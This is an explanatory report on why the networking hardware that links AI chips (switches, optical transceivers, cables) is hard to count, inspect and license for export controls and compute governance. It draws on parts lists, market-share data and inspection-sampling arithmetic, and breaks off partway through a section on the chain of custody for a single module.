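# Why AI networking hardware is hard to track, and what follows for export controls and compute governance

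## What joins AI chips into a cluster, and what would it mean to track it?

AI networking hardware carries data between the processors that companies use to train and run artificial-intelligence models. These processors, called AI chips or accelerators, are mostly data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs). A cluster is a set of AI chips networked to work on one task. Its networking components are the switches, network cards, optical transceivers, cables and fibres that connect the chips. Governments that want to influence who trains the most capable models have so far focused mainly on the chips, above all through US limits on chip exports to China. Some proposals target the networking hardware instead, on the grounds that a chip is far less useful for training when it isn't connected to others.

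### Why one chip is not enough

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by running text through the model in small units called tokens and correcting its errors. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the scale. One data-centre GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory can train GPT-2, an early language model with about 128 million parameters, on about 105,000 tokens a second, or three billion in eight hours. The same chip would need more than three years to train a model ten times larger on a trillion tokens. Memory is the harder limit. A model of 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes before training starts, and training usually takes four to ten times that much memory. A single chip holds tens of gigabytes, or at most a few hundred.

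So engineers split the work, usually in several ways at once. In data parallelism, each chip holds a copy of the model and processes different text. After every round, the chips combine their corrections, called gradients, so that the copies stay identical. The gradient is as large as the model, which is 256 megabytes for the small model above. A common method passes slices of the gradient around a ring of *p* chips. Each chip sends 2(*p* − 1)/*p* times the gradient's size, or about 450 megabytes per update with eight chips. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers of the model on different chips, and each chip sends its intermediate results to the next, about 50 megabytes at a time in the same example. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside every layer and is by far the most demanding. In the example, eight chips have to combine 50 megabytes of results every 1.5 milliseconds.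 Even for this model, which is tiny by present standards, the ring formula implies that each chip would have to send nearly 60 gigabytes a second to keep the exchange from taking longer than the arithmetic.

All this happens in lockstep, so every chip has to wait for the slowest message. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz et al., 2026) describes data centres that run a single training job on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, each with a network connection of 800 gigabits a second or more, where a momentary jam can leave tens of thousands of chips underused. Most of the researchers work for NVIDIA, which sells equipment meant to prevent such jams. But *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji et al., 2025), which describes the communication software Meta built for its Llama 4 models, also reports that the usual methods ran into limits of speed and delay at this scale.

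### The path of one message

When an AI chip in one rack sends part of a gradient to a chip in another, the network card in its server reads the data directly from the chip's memory, bypassing the server's main memory, and splits it into addressed packets. An optical transceiver, a small plug-in module, then converts the electrical signal into light. According to Quinn in the newsletter ChinaTalk, the module contains a digital signal processor that cleans up the signal, a laser that supplies the light, and a microcontroller that manages both. A fibre carries the light to a switch, where a detector in another transceiver turns it into a faint current and an amplifier makes that current strong enough to read. The switch reads each packet's address, picks a port and sends the packet on through another transceiver and fibre. A second network card writes the data directly into the receiving chip's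 memory.

Most packets pass through more than one switch. In Meta's design, one layer of switches joins the GPUs in a rack, a second joins the racks in what Meta calls an AI zone, and a third joins the zones in a building. Direct links connect the buildings. Si and colleagues report that delays between chips in different racks are 7 times as long as between chips in the same rack, rising to 15 times between zones and 30 times between buildings. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes the same layout and treats using several buildings as unavoidable above 100,000 GPUs.

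### Copper inside the rack, light between racks

At high data rates, successive signals in a copper wire overlap, and the effect worsens with length. Optical fibre avoids this problem, but according to Quinn, an optical module draws about a hundred times as much power as a one-metre passive copper cable. Operators therefore use copper inside the rack and fibre between racks.

The short links are also the fastest. NVIDIA connects the 72 GPUs in its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack through a copper "spine" and presents the result as one giant GPU. 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：CPO在AI資料中心光通訊模組滲透率 2030年有望達35%*, a Taiwanese news report on findings by the market-research firm TrendForce, reports that NVIDIA's newest in-rack links carry 3.6 terabytes a second for each GPU and that copper's useful reach at such speeds is under a metre. This is more than ten times the capacity between each GPU and the rest of the cluster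 in the designs of Khashab and colleagues, which is 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) a second. Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside the fast group and send less frequent exchanges over the slower network.

The fastest links are built into the rack, so anyone who obtains the rack already has them. A rule on separately sold transceivers or switches would therefore affect only the traffic between racks.

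The border between copper and fibre will also move. Rakesh Chopra of Cisco, a maker of network equipment, says that tightly linked groups of chips are outgrowing the single rack and will need optics (Anthony, 2026, *AI infrastructure networking moves from copper to optics*). The transceiver is changing too. In co-packaged optics, the parts that convert between electrical signals and light share a base with the switch chip, so that end of the link needs no plug-in transceiver. Only the lasers, which are fewer and more powerful than before, sit in a separate plug-in module. NVIDIA offers a switch of this kind with 512 ports of 800 gigabits a second. TrendForce expects the technology to account for about 0.5% of optical modules in AI data centres in 2026 and perhaps 35% by 2030. If that happens, a register of plug-in transceivers would miss a good part of the optical links.

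### Why governance looks to compute, and whether the reasons carry over

The standard case for governing AI through its hardware comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Computing power, or compute, comes from physical machines, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are information that anyone with a copy can duplicate at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute lends itself to regulation because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. Their argument is about AI chips and whole clusters, but networking components share some of these properties.

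An AI cluster is easier to **detect** than its parts. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 20,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting the network, storage and cooling, and a site that size needs large buildings, permits and a grid connection. Finding the site also means finding its network, but the network adds little to the site's visibility, and transceivers stored in a warehouse can't be detected by their power draw. Ordinary data centres buy switches and transceivers too, so a purchase is weak evidence of an AI cluster. An inspector may learn more from a running network in a known data centre than a customs officer could from its parts, because training and everyday use of a model produce different traffic patterns. Avesani and colleagues note that standard tools can capture and read packet headers on an Ethernet network, whereas NVIDIA's proprietary links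 inside the server are hard to observe.

A network switch is as excludable as an AI chip in the narrow sense that its holder can keep others from using it, since it is a physical object and two clusters cannot use the same port at once. But a regulator also needs a buyer refused by one seller to have nowhere else to go. This is the case for AI chips because few companies can make capable ones. Buyers of networking hardware have more alternatives because much of the traffic in AI clusters runs over Ethernet, the common standard in ordinary data centres, with an addition called RoCE that lets network cards read and write the memory of distant machines.

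Chips are easy to quantify. An official can multiply their number by the operations each performs per second to get some indication of what the owner could train. Networking parts can also be counted and have rated speeds, but these don't combine into a comparable measure. The NVIDIA switch with 512 ports of 800 gigabits a second can also be set up with 2,048 ports of 200, so even the number of connections on one switch depends on how its owner configures it. Avesani and colleagues conclude that no single figure, including link speed, is enough to characterise the communication of a training run. Bandwidth can still help define a cluster in law. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites the 2023 US executive order that required reports on computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second with networking above 100 gigabits a second. A later order revoked it in January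 2025.

The difference is widest in the supply chain. Sastry and colleagues, using figures from 2024 and earlier, found that TSMC of Taiwan did about 90% of the contract manufacturing of the most advanced chips, ASML of the Netherlands was the only maker of the lithography machines used to produce them, and NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. All three companies are in the United States or in places that work closely with it. The world's largest vendor of optical transceivers, Zhongji Innolight, is Chinese. Quinn describes a chain in which Chinese firms lead in finished modules, rely on Western suppliers for parts further up, and hold a strong position again in the basic materials. This supply chain is also concentrated, but the United States can hardly withhold modules from China when Chinese companies already make them for the rest of the world.

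### Export controls and licences

An export control forbids sending a listed item to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses, without a government licence. The exporter's application states what the item is, who will receive it and for what purpose, and the authority grants the licence, refuses it or sets conditions. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules for commercial goods. Its October 2022 and October 2023 controls use performance thresholds to define the AI chips they cover, under entries 3A090 and 4A090 in its control list.

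Such a system needs a definition that a seller can apply to a product and some way to learn what happens after the sale. Ansari says bluntly that the chip controls don't provide the second. They depend on someone being able to verify the end user, detect diversion through third countries and stop buyers from pooling weaker chips, but they don't provide the means to do any of this.

Import rules are a separate matter, although they cover some of the same parts. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, was drafting a ban on new models of Chinese optical transceivers because officials feared data theft, malware and sabotage in American networks. Quinn finds only the sabotage plausible. Such a ban would keep foreign parts out of American data centres, but it would not stop foreign clusters from getting parts.

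### What tracking means

Tracking hardware means keeping a checkable record of where items are and who holds them. The simplest tool is a registry, a central ledger of items and owners. Sastry and colleagues outline one for AI chips: makers, sellers and resellers report every transfer, each chip carries a unique identifier, and auditors look for missing chips. They say it is still an open question how to attach the identifier cheaply and securely. Their registry also relies on advanced chips being so hard to make that hardly anyone could build a factory to produce unregistered ones. A regulator could not assume the same about cables or transceivers.

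A custody record tracks an item from the factory through the testing firm and the distributor to the data-centre operator, so that a gap shows where it went missing. Inspection checks both kinds of record against the equipment, which means a person opens the rack and looks at what is there. In a large cluster, that person has to check a great many small parts, which, according to Khashab and colleagues, include hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables.

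The remaining method is a remote signal, by which a device proves its identity, location or activity from a distance. Researchers have proposed AI chips that would do this with cryptographic keys. Networking parts differ in whether they could do the same. A switch runs software and already reports on its own traffic, so it could conceivably report to an outsider too. A transceiver has a microcontroller and a little memory that the switch can read, so it could carry an identifier. But Quinn notes that it has no management connection of its own to the outside, so it could not report to an outsider on its own. Passive copper cables and optical fibre cannot report anything.

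### The best reason to consider the network anyway

Training the largest models efficiently requires a fast network between chips. Without one, 100,000 AI chips are 100,000 small machines, none of which can hold a frontier model in memory, let alone train it in a reasonable time. Many other uses need far fewer connected chips. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running one copy of a finished model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, and smaller scientific or commercial models do not need a giant cluster. A limit on connections could therefore restrict the largest training runs while sparing most other uses, which a ban on the chips cannot do. Sastry and colleagues make this argument for restricting communication beyond an authorised group of chips, though they call mechanisms of this type speculative and unproven.

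Slow links make training slower and more expensive, but nobody has shown a speed below which it becomes impossible. In Meta's network for Llama 4, the links between zones can carry roughly a third of the traffic that the chips inside a zone could send. In its network for Llama 3, they could carry a seventh. Engineers who know where capacity is limited can arrange the work around those limits, although in both cases they also had high-capacity links inside each zone.

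The argument also concerns whether chips can communicate, which is a separate question from whether a given part is for sale. Sastry and colleagues would build the restriction into the chip, so that it applies whatever cable the owner plugs in. A licence requirement for switches or transceivers could isolate chips to the same degree only by keeping enough of those parts, and of everything that could replace them, from the buyer.

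## How many networking parts does a cluster need, and could an inspector account for them?

A regulator who wants to deny a buyer networking parts, or count them, first has to know how many a cluster needs. The usual reference is the fat-tree, a network of identical switches arranged in layers, where each layer can send as much traffic upward as it receives from below. In principle, this lets every chip exchange data with any other at full speed. Few operators build exactly this design, but it is a good benchmark because its parts list can be calculated from the number of ports on each switch.

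### The parts list of a fat-tree

In a three-layer network of switches with *k* ports each, every bottom-layer switch connects half its ports to endpoints and half to the middle layer, so it serves *k*/2 endpoints. An endpoint here is one AI chip with its own network card. A block has *k*/2 bottom switches and *k*/2 middle switches, with one link from every bottom switch to every middle switch, so it serves *k*²/4 endpoints. The middle switches use the other half of their ports for *k*²/4 links upward, one to each switch in the top layer. Each top-layer switch has *k* ports, so it can connect to *k* blocks. The whole network therefore has *k*³/4 endpoints and 5*k*²/4 switches, with *k*² switches in the blocks and *k*²/4 in the top layer.

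The endpoints connect to the bottom layer through *k*³/4 links, one per endpoint. The bottom and middle layers each have as many links going up as going down, so another *k*³/4 links connect the bottom layer to the middle, and another *k*³/4 connect the middle to the top. That makes three links per endpoint. If every link is optical, each needs a transceiver at both ends, or six transceivers per endpoint.

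With 64-port switches, the network has 65,536 endpoints, 5,120 switches, 196,608 links and 393,216 transceivers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, lists the same numbers of endpoints and switches but only 131,072 links, because it leaves out the third of the links that end at a chip. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) gives a formula for the lower figure, *k*³/2, and labels it as the number of links between switches. A rule that required operators to declare their links would have to specify whether links to chips count.

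Smaller networks can work with two layers of switches, while larger ones need four. *Automated Design of Two-Layer Fat-Tree Networks* (2013) counts three switch ports per connected machine with two layers and five with three. Including the port on the machine's own network card, that makes four and six link ends per machine, and a fourth layer would make it eight. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024) considers a data centre with a networking budget of $5 billion, a tenth of its total cost. A standard fat-tree there would need four layers, 87,500 switches and 2.4 million links between switches. Four layers means three such links per endpoint, which implies about 800,000 chips. If every link is optical, with a transceiver at each end, the network would need 6.4 million transceivers.

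### Why real clusters need fewer

If the links from the chips to the bottom layer are short enough for copper, the 64-port example needs two fewer transceivers per endpoint, which brings the total to 262,144. One plug-in module can serve two links, and if all of them do, the total falls to 131,072. Two engineers could therefore build the same network with the same chips and switches, yet one could order three times as many modules as the other.

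Mixed arrangements are common. Meta's *OCP Summit 2025* (2025) describes single 400-gigabit modules at the servers and twin-port modules at the switches. A three-layer network built this way, with optics on every link, would need 3.5 modules per endpoint. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) describes 800-gigabit modules that each split into four 200-gigabit links, in a network that OpenAI has used to train its recent models.

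Some designs also save whole layers. DeepSeek's servers have eight GPUs and eight network cards, and each card connects to a separate two-layer network, or plane. A chip that has to reach another plane first passes its data to a neighbour in the same server. Eight planes of 2,048 endpoints can serve 16,384 GPUs with 768 switches and no third layer. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* estimates the cost at $4,390 per endpoint, against $7,500 for the three-layer network. In a test with 2,048 GPUs, training ran as fast on the planes as on a more conventional layout. (DeepSeek stopped at just over 2,000 GPUs because of what the paper calls policy and regulatory constraints.)

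NVIDIA publishes a complete parts list, *Major Components*, for one of its standard clusters. The cluster has 127 servers with eight B200 chips each, or 1,016 chips. The network that joins them has 48 switches, 2,044 fibre cables and 2,048 transceivers, and nearly all the transceivers are twin-port. This is two transceivers per chip instead of six, because a two-layer network has four link ends per chip and each twin-port transceiver serves two of them.

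The same list shows that it would be hard to tell from a part what it is used for. The 16 switches in the cluster's storage network are the same model as the 48 in the main network, which connects the chips, and 369 of the storage network's transceivers have the same part number as 1,536 of those in the main network. NVIDIA also says the quantities are estimates to be settled for each site, so an inspector couldn't expect a real cluster to match the published list exactly.

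An inspector also couldn't work out the number of chips from the number of switches. In NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, the design for 9,216 chips of the GB200 generation has 512 bottom switches, 384 middle switches and 144 top switches. Each bottom switch serves 18 chips in one rack, compared with 32 in the textbook version. NVIDIA advises customers who buy fewer servers than the standard unit contains to install the unit's full set of switches and leave part of the network unused. The switch count also excludes the links inside each rack, which total 1,296 because each of the 72 chips has 18.

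| Network | AI chips | Switches | Chips per switch | Transceivers per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer fat-tree, single-port modules | 65,536 | 5,120 | 12.8 | 6 |
| Three-layer fat-tree, twin-port modules | 65,536 | 5,120 | 12.8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek's eight planes at full size, single-port modules | 16,384 | 768 | 21.3 | 4 |
| NVIDIA's B200 design | 1,016 | 48 | 21.2 | 2 |
| NVIDIA's GB200 design | 9,216 | 1,040 | 8.9 | not given |

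The fat-tree and DeepSeek rows assume optics on every link.

### A few hours of world output

A cluster of 10,000 chips would need between 20,000 and 60,000 transceivers at these ratios. According to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026), a market-research release, makers shipped over 42 million transceiver modules of 400 gigabits a second or faster in 2025, over 80% more than the year before. The cluster would use 0.05% to 0.14% of the 2025 total. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026) reports shipments of almost 20 million modules in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, makers ship 60,000 modules every six or seven hours. The release also forecasts shipments of more than 10 million 1.6-terabit modules, the newest type, over the year.

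I-Connect007's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* cites a TrendForce projection of over 92 million transceivers in 2026, up from 26.5 million in 2023. A single mid-sized maker could supply a very large cluster. Applied Optoelectronics, an American company, expects to be able to make over 500,000 modules of 800 gigabits or 1.6 terabits a month by the end of 2026 (*AOI Receives First Volume Order of 1.6T Data Center Transceivers*, 2026). At that rate, it could produce the 393,216 modules of the 64-port example in under four weeks.

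Prices are harder to find. Applied Optoelectronics values its order at more than $200 million but gives neither the quantity nor the unit price. Cignal AI's *Optical Component Revenue Reaches Nearly $25B in 2025* (2026) mentions a quarter with over 10 million fast modules and over $5 billion in revenue, or about $500 each. The full-year 2025 figures give about $450, and the early 2026 figures give a little under $400. These averages are rough and probably too high, since the annual and 2026 revenue totals include other products besides fast modules.

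Cignal AI says shipments in 2025 were split between 400-gigabit and 800-gigabit modules. If the split was even, buyers paid about 75 cents per gigabit. At that rate, a 400-gigabit module would cost $300, an 800-gigabit module $600 and a 1.6-terabit module $1,200. The $1,200 figure is the least reliable, because a new generation usually costs more per gigabit at first. Lightwave's *AI-driven datacenter and transport builds drove optical component revenue to almost $25B* reports that Cignal AI expects the average price to fall below 40 cents per gigabit by about 2029.

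An AI chip for data centres costs tens of thousands of dollars, as much as several dozen transceivers. The figures in *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* imply a total cost of about $62,000 per connected chip, including the building and its contents. So the chips for a 10,000-chip cluster cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while the transceivers cost perhaps $10 million to $30 million. A bank, an auditor or a customs office has far more reason to examine the chip purchase than the transceiver purchase.

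A cluster's tiny share of the world's module output is a weaker argument against tracking modules than it looks, because its share of chip output is tiny too. *Top Optical Transceiver Manufacturers in 2026*, a module seller's web page and not a strong source, says Google forecast nearly four million of its own AI chips for 2026. Ten thousand chips would be about 0.25% of that number and an even smaller share of all makers' output. The number of modules rises with the number of chips, so a cluster that accounts for a small share of one total accounts for a small share of the other. Modules differ from chips in that there are many more of them and each is worth far less.

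Ordinary data centres may also provide less cover for diverted orders than they once did. Semiconductor Today's *AI optical transceiver market to grow 57% to US$26bn in 2026* (2026) gives TrendForce's estimate of $16.5 billion for AI transceivers in 2025. That would be most of Cignal AI's total of just over $19 billion for all data-centre optics, though the two firms may define their categories differently. If the comparison is even roughly right, a diverted order would be hidden mainly among orders from legitimate AI data centres.

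### Three hundred checks

Suppose a regulator has a list of every module that a company should hold, and a fraction *f* of the listed modules is missing. A randomly chosen module is in place with probability 1 − *f*, so an inspector who makes *n* random checks has a 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of finding at least one missing. For a 95% chance, the inspector needs 299 checks if 1% of the modules are missing and 2,995 if 0.1% are, or roughly 3/*f* checks in general.

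An inspector would need to check only a small random sample, because for a given share of missing modules, the length of the list hardly affects the number of checks needed. If an inspector had a perfect list of the 42 million fast modules shipped in 2025, and 60,000 of them had disappeared into an undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips, about 2,100 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing module.

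Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applies the same reasoning to AI chips. He proposes that inspectors check random samples of chips for signs of a forbidden training run, and assumes that one inspector can verify at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, two people could check the 2,100 modules in about a year. Shavit considers a larger case, with ten million chips worldwide and a training run of 10²⁵ operations that inspectors should have a 90% chance of catching within 30 days of its end. Because such a run could occupy as few as one chip in 8,000, and the sampling has to be repeated every month, he estimates that inspectors would need to make about 232,000 checks a year. That would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

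But checking a chip would tell the inspector more than checking a transceiver, which would show only that the part is in its proper slot. In Shavit's scheme, chips save occasional fingerprints of the model in their memory, so an inspector could still find evidence of a forbidden run on a chip that is where it should be.

The formula also assumes a complete list of modules, which is hard to compile. An inspector can't sample a module that nobody listed, so if a maker sells 60,000 modules to an undeclared buyer and reports nothing, no number of checks will reveal the sale. Someone would have to collect sales records from every maker and reseller, and Cignal AI names 40 companies in the market it covers. Hardware that a company builds for itself may never generate a sales record. This may be why Cignal AI's forecast for optical circuit switches, which steer light between fibres without converting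 it to electricity, leaves out Google's internal use.

Inspectors can partly make up for a bad list by picking modules in the racks and checking whether they are on it. This catches unlisted parts in declared buildings, but not in buildings the inspectors don't know about.

Inspectors would also need access to the buildings where the hardware is installed. In RCR Wireless' *Inside the coherent pluggable flywheel* (2026), Cignal AI's founder Andrew Schmitt says that five or fewer large cloud companies now spend more on optical gear in North America than everyone else combined. Inspectors who could enter those companies' buildings would therefore reach a large part of the hardware in the region. But those companies are among the less likely to house a smuggled cluster, and a buyer abroad who wants to avoid the rules has no reason to let inspectors in.

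Checking modules is awkward even in a cooperative data centre. To read a label, an inspector may have to pull the module out, which cuts the link. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* reports that OpenAI's training network survives most faults of this kind, but not the loss of the module at a chip's network card, because all of the card's links go down together and its connections fail. The inspector could instead use the switches to read the serial numbers of everything plugged into them. This is quick and interrupts nothing, but it relies on software that the owner controls. Modules are also small enough to carry from one hall to the next between two visits, so the inspector would need to choose the sample on the spot and check different sites at the same time.

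### Losses that look innocent

Optical modules break and operators replace them. If 1% fail each year, the 64-port example needs about 3,900 replacements annually. At six modules per endpoint, an owner who falsely reported these failures could gain enough modules each year for about 650 more chips. At NVIDIA's ratio of two per chip, the same modules would serve nearly 2,000 chips.

Measured rates seem to be lower. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production data from the Chinese company Alibaba, in which 0.057% of the links between network cards and the first switches failed each month, or about 0.7% a year. If that rate held for all 196,608 links in the example, and every failure required one new module, the owner would need about 1,350 replacements a year, enough for about 220 chips. Both assumptions favor an owner who wants to cheat. A link can fail because of the cable or the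 port, and many faults clear without any repair. In OpenAI's network, links between switches drop out and return at a steady rate during training, mostly without harming the job. But each of these events leaves a log entry, which an owner could cite as the reason for removing a healthy module.

An operator can hide invented failures because the inspector doesn't know the normal failure rate, which can vary with the model, the batch and the temperature of the hall. If the inspector knew that 1,350 failures a year were normal, several hundred invented ones would stand out, because chance alone would rarely move the figure by more than 75 or so. Even a careful test may not establish the normal rate. Converge Digest's *PECC Summit Meta's Drew Alduino on AI Networking Reliability Walls* reports that Meta had accumulated about two million hours of testing on plug-in modules. That equals 228 modules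 running for a year, and at a failure rate of 1% it would produce two or three failures, too few to tell 1% from 2%. An operator with several hundred thousand modules learns its own rate very well, but the inspector has to take the operator's word for it.

Sampling also takes many more checks when some modules go missing for legitimate reasons. If 1% of the modules on a list are missing for such reasons, 300 checks will almost certainly find at least one missing module, but that won't be evidence of wrongdoing. The inspector has to estimate the loss rate instead. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from 1.5%, with a 5% risk of error either way, takes about 5,300 checks, even if the inspector already knows the legitimate rate.

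The obvious remedy is to make owners hand over a failed plug-in module before they can strike it off the list. A few thousand finger-sized modules would fit in a few crates. The requirement would stop the simplest fraud, in which the owner only has to report a loss, but the inspector would still have to confirm that each module handed over is the one on the list. Co-packaged optics might also help. Alduino points out that a failed plug-in module may take down one link, while a failure in co-packaged optics could disable several ports. If a repair means replacing a larger assembly, there are fewer loose parts to lose.

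### What a module can prove about itself

A transceiver usually has a label with the maker's name, a part number and a serial number. Its memory holds the same details, and the switch reads them when someone plugs the transceiver in, so an operator can inventory a whole building with a software query. This works well for ordinary purposes such as warranty claims or recalls, because hardly anyone has a reason to lie.

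A matching serial number is weak evidence when someone has a reason to deceive the inspector. Anyone who can read a serial number can copy it. Labels can come off, and anyone who can rewrite a module's memory can make it report another module's number. A match shows only that someone had access to the number. Two modules with the same number would reveal the fraud, but only if both appeared in records that somebody compared.

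To give a device a cryptographic identity, the maker puts a secret key in a part of its circuit designed never to reveal it, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check signatures. An inspector sends the device a random number, the device signs it with the secret key, and the inspector verifies the signature with the public key. Copying the label, the memory and even all earlier answers doesn't help a forger, because each check uses a different number.

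Such a key is still not completely secure. Shavit warns that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its security features. He therefore wants inspectors to look for physical damage too, because, he argues, most such attacks leave marks. Secure circuits and tamper-evident packaging add little to the price of an AI chip worth tens of thousands of dollars. They would add proportionally more to the price of a module worth a few hundred, and someone would have to examine the modules one at a time. The key would also prove only which module responded, and a module sitting unplugged in a warehouse can't respond. Makers could add keys to new modules, but not readily to the 60 million or so fast ones they shipped between January 2025 and March 2026.

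Switches are a more promising place for this kind of identity. They already run software and cost far more than transceivers, and the 64-port example has only 5,120 switches compared with 393,216 transceivers. An inspector with limited time would do better to list the switches and ignore the transceivers. The list would give only a rough estimate of the number of chips in the cluster, since 1,000 switches serve about 8,900 chips in NVIDIA's GB200 design and about 21,000 in its B200 design.

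## Who makes the parts, and why can one maker's part replace another's?

A register of networking parts and a licensing rule would both depend on the companies that sell the parts. The number of sellers and their countries vary a good deal from part to part.

### Innolight's 27% and China's 56%

Market researchers published two easily confused figures in August 2026, after Reuters reported the planned US ban on new Chinese modules. Zhongji Innolight has about 27% of the market for data-centre transceivers, and Chinese companies together have about 56% of the capacity to make optical modules.

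Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) estimates that Innolight took about 27% of revenue from data-centre transceivers in 2025. The American company Coherent took about 17%, followed by Eoptolink, another Chinese company. Lumentum, also American, took about 6%. Other estimates for Innolight are close. Cignal AI puts Innolight's data-centre revenue for 2025 above $5 billion, or roughly 26% of Cignal AI's total of just over $19 billion. Wei, in *China's Innolight Seeks USD8 Billion in Hong Kong's Largest Listing*, puts Innolight's share at 28% of high-speed data-centre transceivers and 21% of optical interconnects, a broader category.

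The ranking below Innolight is less certain. Cignal AI puts Eoptolink ahead of Coherent. *The AI boom's least glamorous winner just filed for a $5bn listing* (The Next Web, 2026) gives Eoptolink's 2025 revenue as about $3.7 billion, which would be 19% of Cignal AI's total if it all came from data-centre optics. Rankings also change fast. In 2022, Innolight and Coherent each sold about $1.4 billion of transceivers, with Cisco and Huawei not far behind, according to LightCounting's *LightTrends Newsletter*. At the time, LightCounting thought Cisco and Huawei might lead the market by the end of the decade.

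TrendForce's *China Accounts for 56% of Global Optical Module Manufacturing* (2026) forecasts that Chinese companies will have about 56% of the world's contract manufacturing capacity for optical modules in 2026. Despite the title, the figure covers Chinese companies' factories wherever they are. Innolight and Eoptolink, for example, have large automated production lines in Thailand. Tom's Hardware's *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (2026) calls the figure a "market share" in its headline and, just below, treats it as a share of capacity for co-packaged optics, a different product.

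| Who | Share | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innolight | about 27% | revenue from data-centre transceivers, 2025 | Counterpoint Research |
| Innolight | 28% | high-speed data-centre transceivers, 2025 | Wei |
| Innolight | 21% | all optical interconnects, 2025 | Wei |
| Chinese makers | about 60% | revenue from data-centre transceivers | Counterpoint Research |
| Chinese makers | nearly two-thirds | units supplied | Counterpoint Research |
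| Chinese makers | about 56% | contract manufacturing capacity, 2026 forecast | TrendForce |
| Chinese exporters to North America | about 46% | contract manufacturing capacity, 2026 forecast | TrendForce |

If other makers earn 40% of the revenue from a third of the units, their average module must sell for about a third more than a Chinese one. One explanation, from TrendForce's *AI Optical Interconnect Boom Drives U.S. Firms to Expand Southeast Asia Outsourcing* (2026), is that American makers tend to focus on expensive types, such as those for long distances, while Chinese suppliers dominate the standardised products that sell in large volumes.

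For an export control, capacity matters more than revenue because it indicates who could fill a new order. Chinese makers that export to North America hold about 46 of the 56 percentage points, and other Chinese makers hold the remaining ten. Ten percent of the 92 million transceivers that TrendForce expects the industry to ship in 2026 would be about nine million, enough for 1.5 to 4.6 million AI chips at two to six transceivers per chip. This is only an indication of scale, because many of those transceivers would be too slow for a new cluster and a maker's share of capacity may differ from its share of output. TrendForce also expects US restrictions to push new Chinese capacity towards the home market and worsen a glut there, so a Chinese buyer who lost access to American transceivers would be buying in an oversupplied market.

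No single company controls the supply. Competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. Innolight's 27% share contributes 729, Coherent's 17% contributes 289 and Lumentum's 6% contributes 36. With Eoptolink and the smaller makers, the total is probably around 1,400, below the 1,800 mark above which US authorities call a market highly concentrated. In data-centre GPUs, NVIDIA's share of over 90% gives more than 8,000 on its own.

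There are fewer independent suppliers than the 40 names on Cignal AI's list suggest. At least six belong to other companies on the list. For example, Cisco owns Acacia, and Finisar is now part of Coherent. Others on the list mainly make components or telecoms equipment.

### Many cable makers, few switch-chip designers

Cables have the most dispersed supply. A passive copper cable consists of shielded wires and two connectors, with no electronics to process the signal. Amphenol and Molex of the United States and Luxshare of China are among the larger makers. Corning in the United States, Prysmian in Italy, Sumitomo and Fujikura in Japan and YOFC in China make optical fibre, which telephone and broadband companies have bought in bulk for decades. The fastest copper cables require precise manufacturing, so not every cable workshop could supply an AI cluster, but nobody could plausibly keep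 a determined buyer from getting cables.

Ethernet switches have many sellers too. Cisco, Arista, HPE and NVIDIA sell them in the United States, and Huawei, H3C and Ruijie in China. Accton of Taiwan and Celestica of Canada build switches for large cloud companies, partly in Southeast Asia. Far fewer companies supply the switch chips inside these products. Broadcom is the leading independent supplier, and NVIDIA, Cisco and Marvell are its main rivals at the highest speeds. Huawei and Centec design switch chips in China but have less access to the most advanced chip factories.

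NVIDIA, Broadcom, AMD and Intel sell network cards, and Amazon designs its own. NVIDIA became the leading supplier for AI clusters after it bought the Israeli company Mellanox in 2020.

A regulator who wanted complete sales records would need to approach a handful of designers for switch chips and a few dozen makers for modules. For cables and fibre, even listing the companies would be hard.

### One module and six changes of hands

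The company whose brand is on a module may not have built it. Cignal AI names NVIDIA among the leading vendors of 800-gigabit modules, although NVIDIA relies on other companies to manufacture its hardware. Coherent and Lumentum used to make most of their modules themselves. According to TrendForce, they now give more of the work to outside factories in Southeast Asia, including those of Taiwanese companies new to optics.

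Suppose a contract factory in Thailand assembles an 800-gigabit module for an American brand. The factory aligns the optics, tests the module and writes a serial number into its memory. At this point, one company in one country has the module's whole record.

The brand owner is the first to buy the batch, and may put its own part number on it. Ownership passes from a Thai company to an American one, but the boxes may go straight to a warehouse in Singapore. A custody record therefore has to track both owner and location from the first sale.

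Next, a distributor buys several thousand modules and splits them among its customers. It can run its business by counting boxes and part numbers, but a custody record would require it to note which customer received each serial number.

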